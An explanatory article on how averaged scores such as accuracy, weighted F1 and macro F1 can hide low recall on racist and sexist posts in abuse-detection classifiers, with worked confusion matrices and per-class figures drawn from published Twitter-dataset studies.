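# Low recall on racist and sexist content behind high average F1 scores in abuse detection

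## The labels, the datasets and the scores

An abusive-language classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text, usually a social media post, to one of a few categories, called classes or labels, such as racism, sexism or neither. To build one, developers collect posts, have people label them, and fit a statistical model to most of the labeled posts. They keep the rest as a test set and compare the program's labels with the human ones.

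Most papers report that comparison as one averaged score. Racist and sexist posts often make up a small part of the test set, so a program can miss most posts of one kind and still get a good average.

"Abuse" is a loose term. *Tackling Online Abuse*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), applies it to any expression intended to denigrate or offend a person or group. The survey also repeats a distinction from earlier work between explicit abuse, which contains slurs or threats, and implicit abuse, which uses sarcasm, metaphor or ambiguous terms. Implicit abuse is harder for both people and programs to detect, and the survey puts most sexism in that category.

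### Who uses classifiers, and whom the errors hurt

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI offer classifiers as online services. A website sends in a comment and gets back a verdict or a score. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five such services, reports that OpenAI's also filters hate speech for ChatGPT. The large platforms run their own classifiers. Meta has used AI for years to find abusive posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes its tests of newer tools built on large language models. Meta (2026) plans to give these systems more of the work over the next few years and to keep people for the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. AI was already doing half of the company's content review by June 2026, according to an Axios story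 cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

A classifier can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. If it misses a racist post, the post stays up and continues to harm the people it attacks. Hartmann and colleagues call this under-moderation and note that it can drive those people off a platform. If the classifier flags an innocent post, which is over-moderation, the author loses the chance to speak. That author may well belong to the group the system is supposed to protect, because the services Hartmann and colleagues audited wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech. A plain count of mistakes gives both errors the same weight.

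Companies' public figures do not help much in estimating recall on racist and sexist content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of content. That is a share of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, hundreds of billions of items, so even 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. The figure also leaves out abusive posts that stayed up. In November 2026 Meta employees complained that AI moderation was removing posts it should have left alone. In a reply quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations, but the quoted reply does not break these figures down by kind of abuse.

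### Two datasets

Two collections of tweets turn up again and again in research on this problem.

The older dataset comes from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), which labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither using eleven criteria. A tweet qualifies if it uses a racial or sexist slur, tries to silence a minority, negatively stereotypes one, or defends xenophobia or sexism, so it can qualify without containing a rude word.

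*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) uses different categories, chosen to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive, such as a quoted rap lyric. It defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. At least three crowd workers judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label.

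| Dataset | Class | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 1,972 | 11.7% |
| | sexism | 3,383 | 20.0% |
| | neither | 11,559 | 68.3% |
| Davidson and colleagues | hate speech | 1,430 | 5.8% |
| | offensive language | 19,190 | 77.4% |
| | neither | 4,163 | 16.8% |

Both teams found their tweets largely by searching for particular words, so the shares describe the datasets and not Twitter.

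The counts differ slightly between papers, so two papers that name the same dataset may not have tested on exactly the same posts. Davidson and colleagues reported 24,802 tweets, of which about 5% were hate speech, 76% offensive and 17% neither. The counts in the table add up to 24,783 and come from *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models. The copy of the Waseem and Hovy data in that comparison has only 16,672 tweets. Waseem and Hovy released tweet identifiers and labels without the text, so later users had to fetch the tweets again, and some had presumably disappeared. Missing tweets can't fully explain the difference, because the smaller copy contains 1,976 racist tweets, four more than the original.

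Both datasets are old, but researchers still use them. *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (2026) and *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) both use the Davidson data. The 2025 paper merges hate speech and offensive language into one class "for simplicity", as does *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*. The merged class has 20,620 tweets, of which 1,430 (7%) were originally labeled hate speech. A program could miss all 1,430 and still find 93% of the merged class.

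Zia and Malik (2026), in *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, keep the three classes in one of their experiments and report an F1 of 97%. Their results include 1,972 correctly recognised hate tweets, but the whole dataset has only 1,430. They used SMOTE, which generates synthetic examples of small classes, and the most likely explanation is that some of these examples ended up in the test set. If so, the 97% was measured on a mix of posts quite different from the one in the table.

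### Classes are not target groups

A minority class is a class with few examples in a dataset, whatever the size of the group under attack. Sexism, for example, is a minority class in the Waseem and Hovy data, although women are about half of humanity.

The target group is the group of people a hateful post attacks, and a dataset's classes may not match target groups well. Many of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data concern Islam and Judaism, so a program's success on that class is weak evidence that it can find anti-Black racism. In the Davidson data, the hate class contains both racist and homophobic tweets, while the crowd workers mostly labeled sexist tweets "offensive". Even specialists get this wrong, as when Mishra and colleagues list the Davidson hate class simply as "racist".

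Dividing a class by target can leave very few examples. *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish video clips, has a test set of 278 clips, of which 39 are hate speech. Of those 39, 15 fall under sexism and hostility to LGBTQ+ people, 18 under "others", and 6 under racism and xenophobia. A class's support is its number of test examples. With a support of six, detecting one more or one fewer clip changes recall, the share of those clips found, by about 17 percentage points.

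Some posts are both racist and sexist. Both of the Twitter datasets are single-label, so every post gets exactly one class, whereas a multi-label task allows several. Waseem tried a compromise in a second dataset of 6,909 tweets, also from 2016, by adding a fourth class called "both". According to Mishra and colleagues, 1.41% of those tweets were racist only and 0.70% were racist and sexist. Without the "both" class, a third of the racist tweets would have lost one of their two labels.

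### Precision, recall and F1

Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020), in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, work through an abstract example with 50 items, 25 positive and 25 negative. Suppose the items are posts and "positive" means racist. A table that counts posts by true class and predicted class is a confusion matrix:

| | Program assigns "racist" | Program assigns "not racist" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
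| Truly racist | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Truly not racist | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

"Truly" means according to the human labels, which are themselves open to dispute.

Recall is the share of the truly racist posts that the program finds, here 20 of 25, or 0.80. Precision is the share of the posts it labels "racist" that truly are, here 20 of 30, or 0.67. Low recall means under-moderation. Hartmann and colleagues measure over-moderation with the false positive rate, the share of innocent posts that the program flags, here 10 of 25, or 0.40.

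F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average is. A program with precision of 60% and recall of 100% gets an F1 of 75%, where an ordinary average would give 80%. Swapping the precision and recall values leaves F1 unchanged, so the score alone does not show whether a program misses racist posts or flags too many innocent ones.

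The operator of a classifier can partly choose the balance between the two errors. Many classifiers give each post a score, and the operator sets a decision threshold above which the post counts as racist. A lower threshold finds at least as many racist posts and usually flags more innocent ones. With three or more classes, the classifier usually picks the class with the highest score.

### Four averages

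With more than two classes, each class gets its own precision, recall and F1, calculated by treating that class as "positive" and all the others as "negative". Researchers then have to reduce the three or more F1 scores to one overall score.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) sets out the common ways of scoring a classifier. Let N be the number of posts and n the number of classes. For class i, let sᵢ be its support, the number of posts that truly belong to it, and cᵢ the number of those posts that the program labels correctly. The class's recall is then Rᵢ = cᵢ / sᵢ, and its prevalence, or share of all posts, is sᵢ / N. Σ denotes a sum over all classes.

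| Score | Formula | What it averages |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | Σ cᵢ / N | Every post counts once, whatever its class. |
| Weighted F1 | Σ (sᵢ / N) × F1ᵢ | Each class's F1 counts in proportion to the class's prevalence. |
| Macro F1 | (1/n) × Σ F1ᵢ | Each class's F1 counts equally, however few posts the class has. |
| Macro recall | (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ | Each class's recall counts equally, however few posts the class has. |

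The micro F1 formula applies to single-label tasks with all classes counted, where pooling the counts gives accuracy, the share of posts with the right label. Macro recall is also called balanced accuracy. Opitz describes accuracy as the chance that the program correctly labels a post drawn at random, and macro recall as the chance that it does so when one first draws a class at random and then a post from that class. Under the second method, racist posts come up as often as harmless ones.

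The choice of score hardly matters when the classes are similar in size. Grandini and colleagues also give a confusion matrix with 52 items in four classes of 9, 14, 13 and 16. The program is about equally good at each class, and all four scores fall between 0.70 and 0.72. In the Davidson data, the largest class is thirteen times the size of the smallest.

The name "macro F1" is used for two different formulas. The version in the table averages the F1 scores of the classes. Some researchers, including Grandini and colleagues, instead average the precisions, average the recalls, and take the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the second version is never lower than the first and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. In one of its two-class examples, each class has an F1 of about 0.02, and the second formula gives 0.50. Opitz and Burst recommend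 the first version, and "macro F1" refers to that version from here on.

### What one number leaves open

The papers behind the two datasets differ in how much detail they report. Waseem and Hovy report a best F1 of 73.93 out of 100, with precision of 72.93 and recall of 77.74, but no separate figures for racism and sexism. They also give no formula for the F1. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is about 75.3, so they must have averaged F1 over something, perhaps the classes or the ten rounds of testing.

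Davidson and colleagues report an overall average F1 of 0.90 and a recall of 0.61 for hate, the rarest class. The program therefore misses almost four in ten hateful tweets. Most readers see the headline score first, and those who see only that score can't work out how many hateful tweets the program misses.

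## How an average can stay high while a rare class is missed

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 880 are neither racist nor sexist, 100 are sexist and 20 are racist. The numbers are invented, but 2% racism is realistic. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, list three versions of Waseem's smaller Twitter dataset, and racist tweets make up 1.3% to 1.9% of each. A program sorts the 1,000 posts like this:

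| True class | Program assigns "neither" | Program assigns "sexism" | Program assigns "racism" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 862 | 14 | 4 | 880 |
| Sexism | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Racism | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 896 | 96 | 8 | 1,000 |

The program labels 946 posts correctly, so its accuracy is 0.946, and its weighted F1 is 0.942. Both scores look good, but the program finds only 4 of the 20 racist posts.

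| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.962 | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| Sexism | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| Racism | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.286 |

The unweighted averages are much lower. Macro F1 is 0.691 and macro recall is 0.660.

### Five names for one number

Multiplying and dividing each term of the accuracy formula, Σ cᵢ / N, by the class's support sᵢ changes nothing, and it gives

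accuracy = Σ (sᵢ / N) × (cᵢ / sᵢ) = Σ prevalence × recall

In the example that is 0.88 × 0.980 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.862 + 0.080 + 0.004.

Weighted recall is the same sum, the average of the class recalls weighted by prevalence. It equals accuracy, according to *sklearn.metrics.recall_score*, a manual page for scikit-learn, the Python library that many researchers use to compute these scores.

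Micro F1 also equals accuracy when every post has exactly one label. Each mistake is then a false positive for the class the program chose and a false negative for the class it should have chosen, so the program's 54 mistakes produce 54 false positives and 54 false negatives. Pooled precision and pooled recall are both 946 / (946 + 54), and so is their harmonic mean, micro F1. In a single-label task, accuracy, weighted recall, micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 are all the same number, so a paper that reports all five gives no more information than one that reports only accuracy.

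The racism class contributes 0.02 × its recall to accuracy. If recall on the other classes stays the same, a program that finds every racist post is therefore 2 points more accurate than one that finds none. One more point of recall on harmless posts raises accuracy as much as 44 more points on racist ones. A developer who tunes a program for accuracy would therefore accept a 40-point drop in racism recall to gain one point on harmless posts.

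Average scores also barely reflect improvement on a rare class. A team that raised racism recall from 0.20 to 1.00 would gain only 1.6 points of accuracy, less than it might gain by classifying harmless posts slightly better. Zhang and Luo warned in 2018 that micro averages can mask minority classes in this way, and noted that most hate-speech studies reported micro averages. *Selecting and combining complementary feature representations and classifiers for hate speech detection* (2022) repeated both points.

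Average F1 can stay high even when the missed class isn't tiny. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through an example with 100 items in classes of 50, 30 and 20. Micro F1 is 0.80, although the program misses half of the smallest class.

### Losing racism altogether

The table compares the original program with two variations. One changes the original's four correct "racist" labels to "neither", so it finds none of the racist posts. The other labels all 20 racist posts correctly. All three versions label the other 980 posts the same way.

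| Score | Racism recall 0 | Racism recall 0.20 | Racism recall 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.962 |
| Macro F1 | 0.595 | 0.691 | 0.904 |
| Macro recall | 0.593 | 0.660 | 0.927 |

Missing every post in the rare class lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. With 1,000 test posts, the standard error of an accuracy this high is about 0.7 points, so the accuracies in two papers with different test samples could easily differ by more than 0.4 points through chance.

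Weighted F1 falls by about 0.8 points. Most of the fall comes from racism's own F1, which drops to zero but carries only 2% of the weight. The rest comes from the "neither" class, whose precision drops because the program now labels four more racist posts as harmless. Weighted F1 therefore falls slightly more than accuracy does, but not enough to help anyone notice the problem. Macro F1 falls by almost 10 points.

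### Merging racism and sexism

*Efficient Hate Speech Detection* merges the abusive classes, which can hide the same failure. Suppose the merged class contains 120 racist and sexist posts, and the program flags 86 of them as abusive. Recall on the merged class is then 0.72.

That figure is an average too:

merged recall = (100/120) × 0.80 + (20/120) × 0.30 = 0.72

The program flags 80 of the 100 sexist posts but only 6 of the 20 racist ones, four as racism and two as sexism. Racist posts make up one sixth of the merged class, so a program that flagged the same 80 sexist posts and no racist ones would still have a merged recall of 0.67.

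Merging two of the three classes also raises macro F1 from 0.691 to 0.869, although the program's original predictions are unchanged. Two-class and three-class results on the same dataset are therefore not comparable, even if both are macro F1 scores.

Of the 16 racist posts the program fails to label as racism, it misses 14 entirely and gives 2 the wrong abuse label, a difference that recall alone doesn't show. A platform that removes every kind of abuse would still remove those 2, so its relevant figure is the 30% of racist posts (6 of 20) that the program flags at all. A researcher counting racist posts, or a platform that sends them to a specialist team, would lose all 16, so the relevant figure for them is the 20% labeled as racism. Both figures can be calculated from the full confusion matrix, but not from a two-class matrix unless someone has kept the original labels and split the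 merged class again.

### Micro F1 without "neither"

Micro F1 equals accuracy only if every class counts. Researchers sometimes leave out a large negative class, such as "neither", and scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* gives this as one reason to use micro averages. Pooling only the racism and sexism counts in the example gives 84 true positives, 20 false positives and 36 false negatives:

micro F1 = (2 × 84) / (2 × 84 + 20 + 36) = 0.75

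The score no longer counts the 862 harmless posts that the program correctly leaves alone, but it still counts the false alarms, because each is a false positive for racism or sexism. Racist posts now make up a sixth of the posts counted in recall. Missing all of them lowers the score by 2.3 points to 0.727, compared with a fall of 0.4 points in accuracy.

Multi-label tasks usually work the same way. If "racism" and "sexism" are the only two labels and a harmless post has neither, micro F1 for the same predictions is again 0.75. In a multi-label task, scikit-learn's accuracy function counts a post as correct only if its whole set of labels is right, so accuracy stays at 0.946. If the developers add "neither" as a label, micro F1 is also 0.946. The same predictions can therefore have a micro F1 of 0.75 or 0.946, and a reader can't tell which kind of figure a paper is reporting without knowing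 whether the score includes "neither".

Leaving the harmless class out of the average helps, but the larger abusive class can still outweigh the smaller one, because there are five sexist posts for every racist post.

### What macro F1 still hides

Macro F1 gives racism a third of the weight in a three-class task. The score of 0.691 indicates a problem but doesn't show which class is responsible, because a program with an F1 of 0.286 on sexism and 0.816 on racism would get the same average.

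Macro F1, like the F1 of a single class, also doesn't separate low recall from low precision. Suppose a broader program finds all 20 racist posts but wrongly calls 100 harmless posts racist instead of 4, and treats the remaining posts as before. Its recall on racism is 1.00 and its precision is 20/120, or 0.17. Its F1 on racism is 0.286, the same as that of the original program, which misses most racist posts. Its macro F1 is 0.677, only 1.4 points below the original 0.691, because the extra false alarms only modestly lower the F1 of the large harmless class.

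The problem gets worse with more classes, because each class makes up a smaller share of the average. A program that fails completely on one class can't score above 0.67 when there are three classes, but it can score almost 0.95 when there are 20. A dataset that divides hate speech by target group can easily have that many.

Weighting classes equally can also give a few posts too much influence. Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why only Micro-F1?*, tested models on relation classification, the task of identifying how two things named in a sentence are connected. On one dataset, model A beat model B on micro F1 by 89.1 to 88.4 but lost on macro F1 by 82.7 to 87.8. One of the 18 scored classes had only one test example, which alone can move macro F1 by up to 5.6 points, more than the 5.1-point gap between the models.

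On the other dataset in the same study, two models had micro F1 scores of 71.5 and 72.5 but macro F1 scores of 43.1 and 60.3. Dropping macro F1 would be a mistake, because the two models look nearly equal on micro F1 alone.

Harbecke and colleagues recommend reporting several weightings, and they propose two that lie between weighted F1 and macro F1. One weights each class by its support to the power of ¾. For the 1,000 posts, racism then gets 4.7% of the weight and the average score is 0.915, which is far closer to weighted F1 than to macro F1.

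### Two formulas called macro F1

Opitz and Burst call the two versions of macro F1 "averaged F1", which is the one used so far, and "F1 of averages":

averaged F1 = (1/n) × Σ 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

Here Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the precision and recall of class i, and P̄ and R̄ are their unweighted averages over the n classes. Averaged F1 combines each class's precision only with that class's own recall. In F1 of averages, high precision on one class can make up for low precision on another, and the same is true of recall.

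Their two-class example can be retold as moderation, with 100 racist posts and 10,100 harmless ones. The program flags every racist post, but also 10,000 harmless ones. Racism then has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, while the harmless class has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.01. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so the average F1 is also about 0.02. But precision and recall both average about 0.5 over the two classes, and an F1 calculated from those averages is about 0.50.

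The largest possible gap between averaged F1 and F1 of averages is 0.5 when the number of classes, n, is even and 0.5 − 1/(2n²) when it is odd, or 0.44 for three classes. No sensible program would approach these limits. In the 1,000-post example, averaged F1 is 0.691 and F1 of averages is 0.709.

Smaller gaps can still change a conclusion. Opitz and Burst compare two classifiers, the second of which scores higher than the first on F1 of averages (0.55 against 0.50) but lower on averaged F1 (0.48 against 0.49). They also ran random guessers on 1,000 artificial tasks where one class had 95% of the items. The luckiest guesser got about 0.56 on F1 of averages and about 0.41 on averaged F1. Scikit-learn computes averaged F1, so the formula is clear for papers that say they used it.

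### Opitz's five properties

Researchers often justify macro scores by saying that these scores "treat all classes equally". Opitz formalizes such expectations as five properties and proves which scores have them.

| Property | Meaning | Scores that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A correct prediction never lowers the score, and a wrong one never raises it. | Accuracy, macro precision, macro recall, both macro F1 formulas |
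| Class sensitivity | It can matter in which class a correct or wrong prediction falls. | All except accuracy |
| Class decomposability | The score is an unweighted mean of separate class scores. | Macro precision, macro recall, averaged F1 |
| Prevalence invariance | The score stays the same if classes grow or shrink while the program's behavior within each class does not change. | Macro recall |
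| Chance correction | Random guessing can't score above a known limit, which depends only on the number of classes. | Macro precision, macro recall, both macro F1 formulas |

Weighted F1 has only class sensitivity. It lacks monotonicity, so adding a post that the classifier mislabels to the test set can raise the score. Working through the formula shows that this can happen only when weighted F1 is below 0.5, so the flaw is less serious than it sounds. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

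A program that calls every post "neither" illustrates chance correction. Its accuracy on the 1,000 posts is 0.88, but its macro recall is 0.33, the expected score for any random guesser in a three-class task.

Unlike the other measures, macro recall does not depend on how common each class is. If there were ten times as many harmless posts, 8,800 instead of 880, and the program made the same mistakes at the same rates, it would call 140 harmless posts sexist and 40 racist.

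| Score | 880 harmless posts | 8,800 harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| Macro F1 | 0.691 | 0.537 |
| Macro recall | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| Precision on racism | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Accuracy goes up and macro F1 goes down, even though the program is no better or worse at telling racist posts from harmless ones. Recall for a class doesn't change, because it is calculated only from posts in that class. If the class grows by a factor λ, the number of correctly labeled posts and the total number of posts in the class both grow by λ, so the factor cancels out. Precision divides by all the posts the program assigns to a class, including false alarms from other classes, so it depends on the size of those classes. F1 does too, because it is calculated partly from precision.

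Opitz shows that rescaling the confusion matrix so that all classes have the same size makes any score computed from it independent of how common each class is. Accuracy then equals macro recall, and weighted F1 equals macro F1. For the 1,000 posts, the rescaled macro F1 is 0.616. This figure describes a site where a third of all posts are racist and the program's precision on racism would be 0.98. The rescaled score helps in comparing programs across datasets, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how many false alarms to expect.

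The recalls have another practical use. Opitz points out that they allow an estimate of precision on a new dataset:

precision = recall × prevalence / share of posts assigned to the class

In the enlarged test set, 20 of the 8,920 posts are racist and the program labels 44 as racist, so with a recall of 0.20 its precision is 0.20 × 20/44, or 0.09. To make the same estimate for a new site, we can run the program to find the share of posts it labels racist, but we need another source for the prevalence. The estimate also makes the strong assumption that racist posts on the new site resemble those in the test set. Recall on the new site cannot be estimated from old precision figures in the same way.

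### The geometric mean of recalls

Macro recall can still hide a failed class behind strong ones, since it is an ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the class recalls and takes the nth root:

(0.980 × 0.80 × 0.20)^(1/3) = 0.54

The geometric mean of the recalls keeps all five properties and drops more when one recall is low. The product under the root is the chance that the program correctly labels three posts, one drawn at random from each class, which here is about 16%. The harmonic mean of the recalls has the same properties and is even lower, at 0.41.

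If recall on racism falls to zero, so does the geometric mean of the class recalls. *Collaborative Optimization of Multiclass Imbalanced Learning* (2025), a paper on training with uneven classes, notes that this penalizes poor results on minority classes. Of the single-number scores considered here, only this kind can't be high when a program misses one class completely. But a program with no recall on racism scores zero however well it does on the other classes. When there are many small classes, a program can score zero just because it happens to miss all three posts in one of them.

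The choice between the two averages can change a ranking. In a 2017 tweet sentiment contest that Opitz reanalyzed, one of the joint winners had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65% on the three classes, while the fifth-place system had 70%, 64% and 67%. The winner led on macro recall, 68.1% to 66.9%, but trailed slightly on the geometric mean, 66.5% to 66.8%.

### When accuracy or macro F1 is the better choice

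Macro recall is not the right score for every purpose. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for using it to choose "judges", the classifiers that developers use to measure how often a language model breaks the rules. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 items are violations. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 on the violations and judge B has 0.57, but B raises fewer false alarms. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and macro F1 (0.71 to 0.68), while A scores higher on macro recall (0.81 to 0.75).

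Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, and for their purpose they have a good argument. If the true share of violations is x, a judge will measure

recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

A true difference between two language models is therefore multiplied by a factor equal to recall minus false positive rate. That factor is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, and with two classes it always ranks judges in the same order as macro recall. For a moderator, who isn't comparing averages, the choice between A and B depends on what happens to the flagged items. A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each additional violation.

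Accuracy is the natural choice if the test posts are a fair sample of what a site receives and all mistakes are equally bad. It is also much less noisy than macro recall. A recall of 4 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 42%, and macro recall gives that uncertain estimate a third of the weight. According to scikit-learn's manual, classes are also often not equally important, and macro averages over-emphasize poor results on rare ones.

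Abuse detection, however, usually meets neither condition for using accuracy. Test sets built by keyword search, like the two Twitter datasets, are not fair samples, and few people would consider leaving a racist threat online and flagging a harmless joke equally bad.

The argument for macro F1 is that macro recall is too forgiving of false alarms. The broad program from earlier, which catches all 20 racist posts and calls 100 harmless ones racist, shows the difference:

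| | Original program | Broad program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.946 | 0.866 |
| Macro F1 | 0.691 | 0.677 |
| Macro recall | 0.660 | 0.890 |
| Abusive posts missed entirely | 34 | 20 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 18 | 114 |

The broad program has much higher macro recall, although five out of six posts it labels racist are harmless. Its accuracy is lower than that of a program that never flags anything. The macro F1 scores are nearly tied, because macro F1 depends on recall for every class but also, as Opitz observes, on how closely the number of posts a program assigns to a class matches the number that belong there. This sensibly limits over-flagging for a platform that deletes flagged posts automatically.

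*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) rejects both micro and macro F1 for multi-class tasks, arguing that they break the single decision about each post into separate yes-or-no problems. It recommends expected cost instead, which *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines as the average cost per item, given a chosen cost for each combination of true class and assigned class.

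Accuracy and macro recall can both be expressed as expected costs, in which each mistake has a weight. Giving every mistake a weight of 1 produces the error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy. Macro recall corresponds to weights that rise as a class gets rarer. With 880 harmless posts and 20 racist ones, a mistake on a racist post counts 44 times as much as one on a harmless post. In the enlarged test set with 8,800 harmless posts, it counts 440 times as much. The ratio depends on how the researchers happened to assemble the dataset, not on anyone's view of the harm.

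Choosing between the two programs is simple once each kind of error has an explicit weight. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed abusive post as k, ignoring wrong abuse labels, the original program's total error is 34k + 18 and the broad program's is 20k + 114. The broad program is therefore better once a missed post is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Someone still has to choose k, and a platform's lawyers, its users and the people under attack would probably choose different values.

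## What published results look like class by class

Many papers contain enough figures to work out how well a classifier finds racism or sexism, even when the abstract gives only an average. The studies from 2016 to 2019 are worth reading closely because they include more per-class figures than most recent papers, although researchers have since moved on to larger language models.

Nearly all of these studies used cross-validation. Researchers split the data into, say, ten parts, train the program on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. In stratified cross-validation, every part has the same mix of classes.

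### The two founding papers

Waseem and Hovy used ten-fold cross-validation to compare kinds of input for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Short sequences of characters gave an F1 of 73.89, and sequences of words gave 64.58. Adding the tweeter's gender to the character sequences gave the best score, 73.93, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Without scores for each class, a reader can't tell whether character sequences helped with racism, with sexism or only with harmless tweets.

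Zhang and Luo list both this score and the 0.90 from Davidson and colleagues as micro F1. Neither can be a micro F1 over all three classes, because overall precision and recall would then be equal, and they differ in both papers.

For the hate class alone, Davidson and colleagues report a precision of 0.44 alongside the recall of 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. More than half of the tweets the program labeled as hate speech were something else. The program gave the hate speech label to only about 5% of the offensive tweets, but the dataset has 13 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones. That 5% is roughly 960 tweets, more than the approximately 870 hateful tweets the program found.

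Even the recall of 0.61 may be too high. Davidson and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose a model, then trained the final one on the entire dataset and used it to label the same tweets. The published class figures seem to come from that last step, which would mean the model was tested on its own training data. Zhang and Luo later rebuilt the method with the same kinds of input and tested it on tweets held out from training, where its recall on hate was 0.52 and its precision was 0.15. This isn't an exact replication, because they used a different classifier and merged the other two classes.

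The hate class also includes hate speech against several groups. Davidson and colleagues found that their program detected anti-Black racism and homophobia well but was less reliable on rarer kinds of hate speech, for example in a tweet calling for the deportation of Chinese people. They gave no separate figures for these kinds.

### The missing figures for racism and sexism

Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) reran Waseem and Hovy's character method in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* and published the scores for each class. They used stratified ten-fold cross-validation on the 16,202 tweets they could still retrieve, of which 1,939 were racist and 3,148 sexist. They compared the character method with two neural approaches and with "author profiles", which describe a user's position in the network of who follows whom.

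| Model | Weighted F1 (%) | Racism recall (%) | Sexism recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 83.8 | 67.9 | 64.0 |
| Recurrent neural network | 83.5 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Summed word vectors | 82.4 | 67.8 | 57.4 |
| Author profile only | 71.3 | 0.3 | 75.4 |
| Character sequences + author profile | 87.6 | 74.2 | 79.1 |

The character method has a weighted recall of 84.3% but finds only 64.0% of the sexist tweets. Its recall on harmless tweets must therefore be about 93%. It mislabels about 1,750 of the 5,087 abusive tweets.

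Weighted F1 also ranks the first two models in the wrong order for anyone who cares mainly about recall. The recurrent network finds more of both kinds of abuse than the character method, but its weighted F1 is 0.3 points lower. Based on the recalls, it correctly labels about 240 more abusive tweets and mislabels about 340 more harmless ones. The averages don't show this trade-off, which some moderators would accept and others wouldn't.

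The model that uses only author profiles has a racism recall of 0.31%, or about six of 1,939 tweets, partly because just five accounts wrote all the racist tweets. Its weighted F1 of 71.3% isn't far below Waseem and Hovy's 73.9%, so comparing the two averages wouldn't reveal that it finds almost no racism. Its sexism recall, however, is higher than that of any text-only model.

### Seven datasets, two kinds of classifier

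Zhang and Luo tested five models on seven Twitter datasets with five-fold cross-validation. They report F1 scores in the main tables and recalls in an appendix.

The table compares rebuilt versions of two older methods. One is a support vector machine (SVM), a classical classifier, using the inputs that Davidson and colleagues designed. The other is a convolutional neural network (CNN) that Gambäck and Sikdar published in 2017.

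| Dataset | Micro F1, SVM | Micro F1, CNN | Class and share | Recall, SVM | Recall, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.72 | 0.82 | racism, 12% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| | | | sexism, 19.6% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Waseem's smaller set, amateur labels | 0.81 | 0.92 | racism, 1.9% | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| | | | sexism, 16.3% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Smaller set, expert labels | 0.82 | 0.91 | racism, 1.3% | 0.51 | 0.43 |
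| | | | sexism, 11.8% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Smaller set, combined labels | 0.83 | 0.92 | racism, 1.4% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| | | | sexism, 13.9% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Larger set plus smaller set | 0.72 | 0.82 | racism, 10.8% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| | | | sexism, 20.3% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Davidson, two classes | 0.79 | 0.94 | hate, 5.8% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.79 | 0.90 | hate, 17% | 0.81 | 0.62 |

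The CNN has a higher micro F1 than the SVM on all seven datasets, by 9 to 15 points, but lower recall in 11 of the 12 comparisons on an abusive class. A researcher who chose between them by micro F1 would therefore always pick the CNN, which nearly always misses more abuse.

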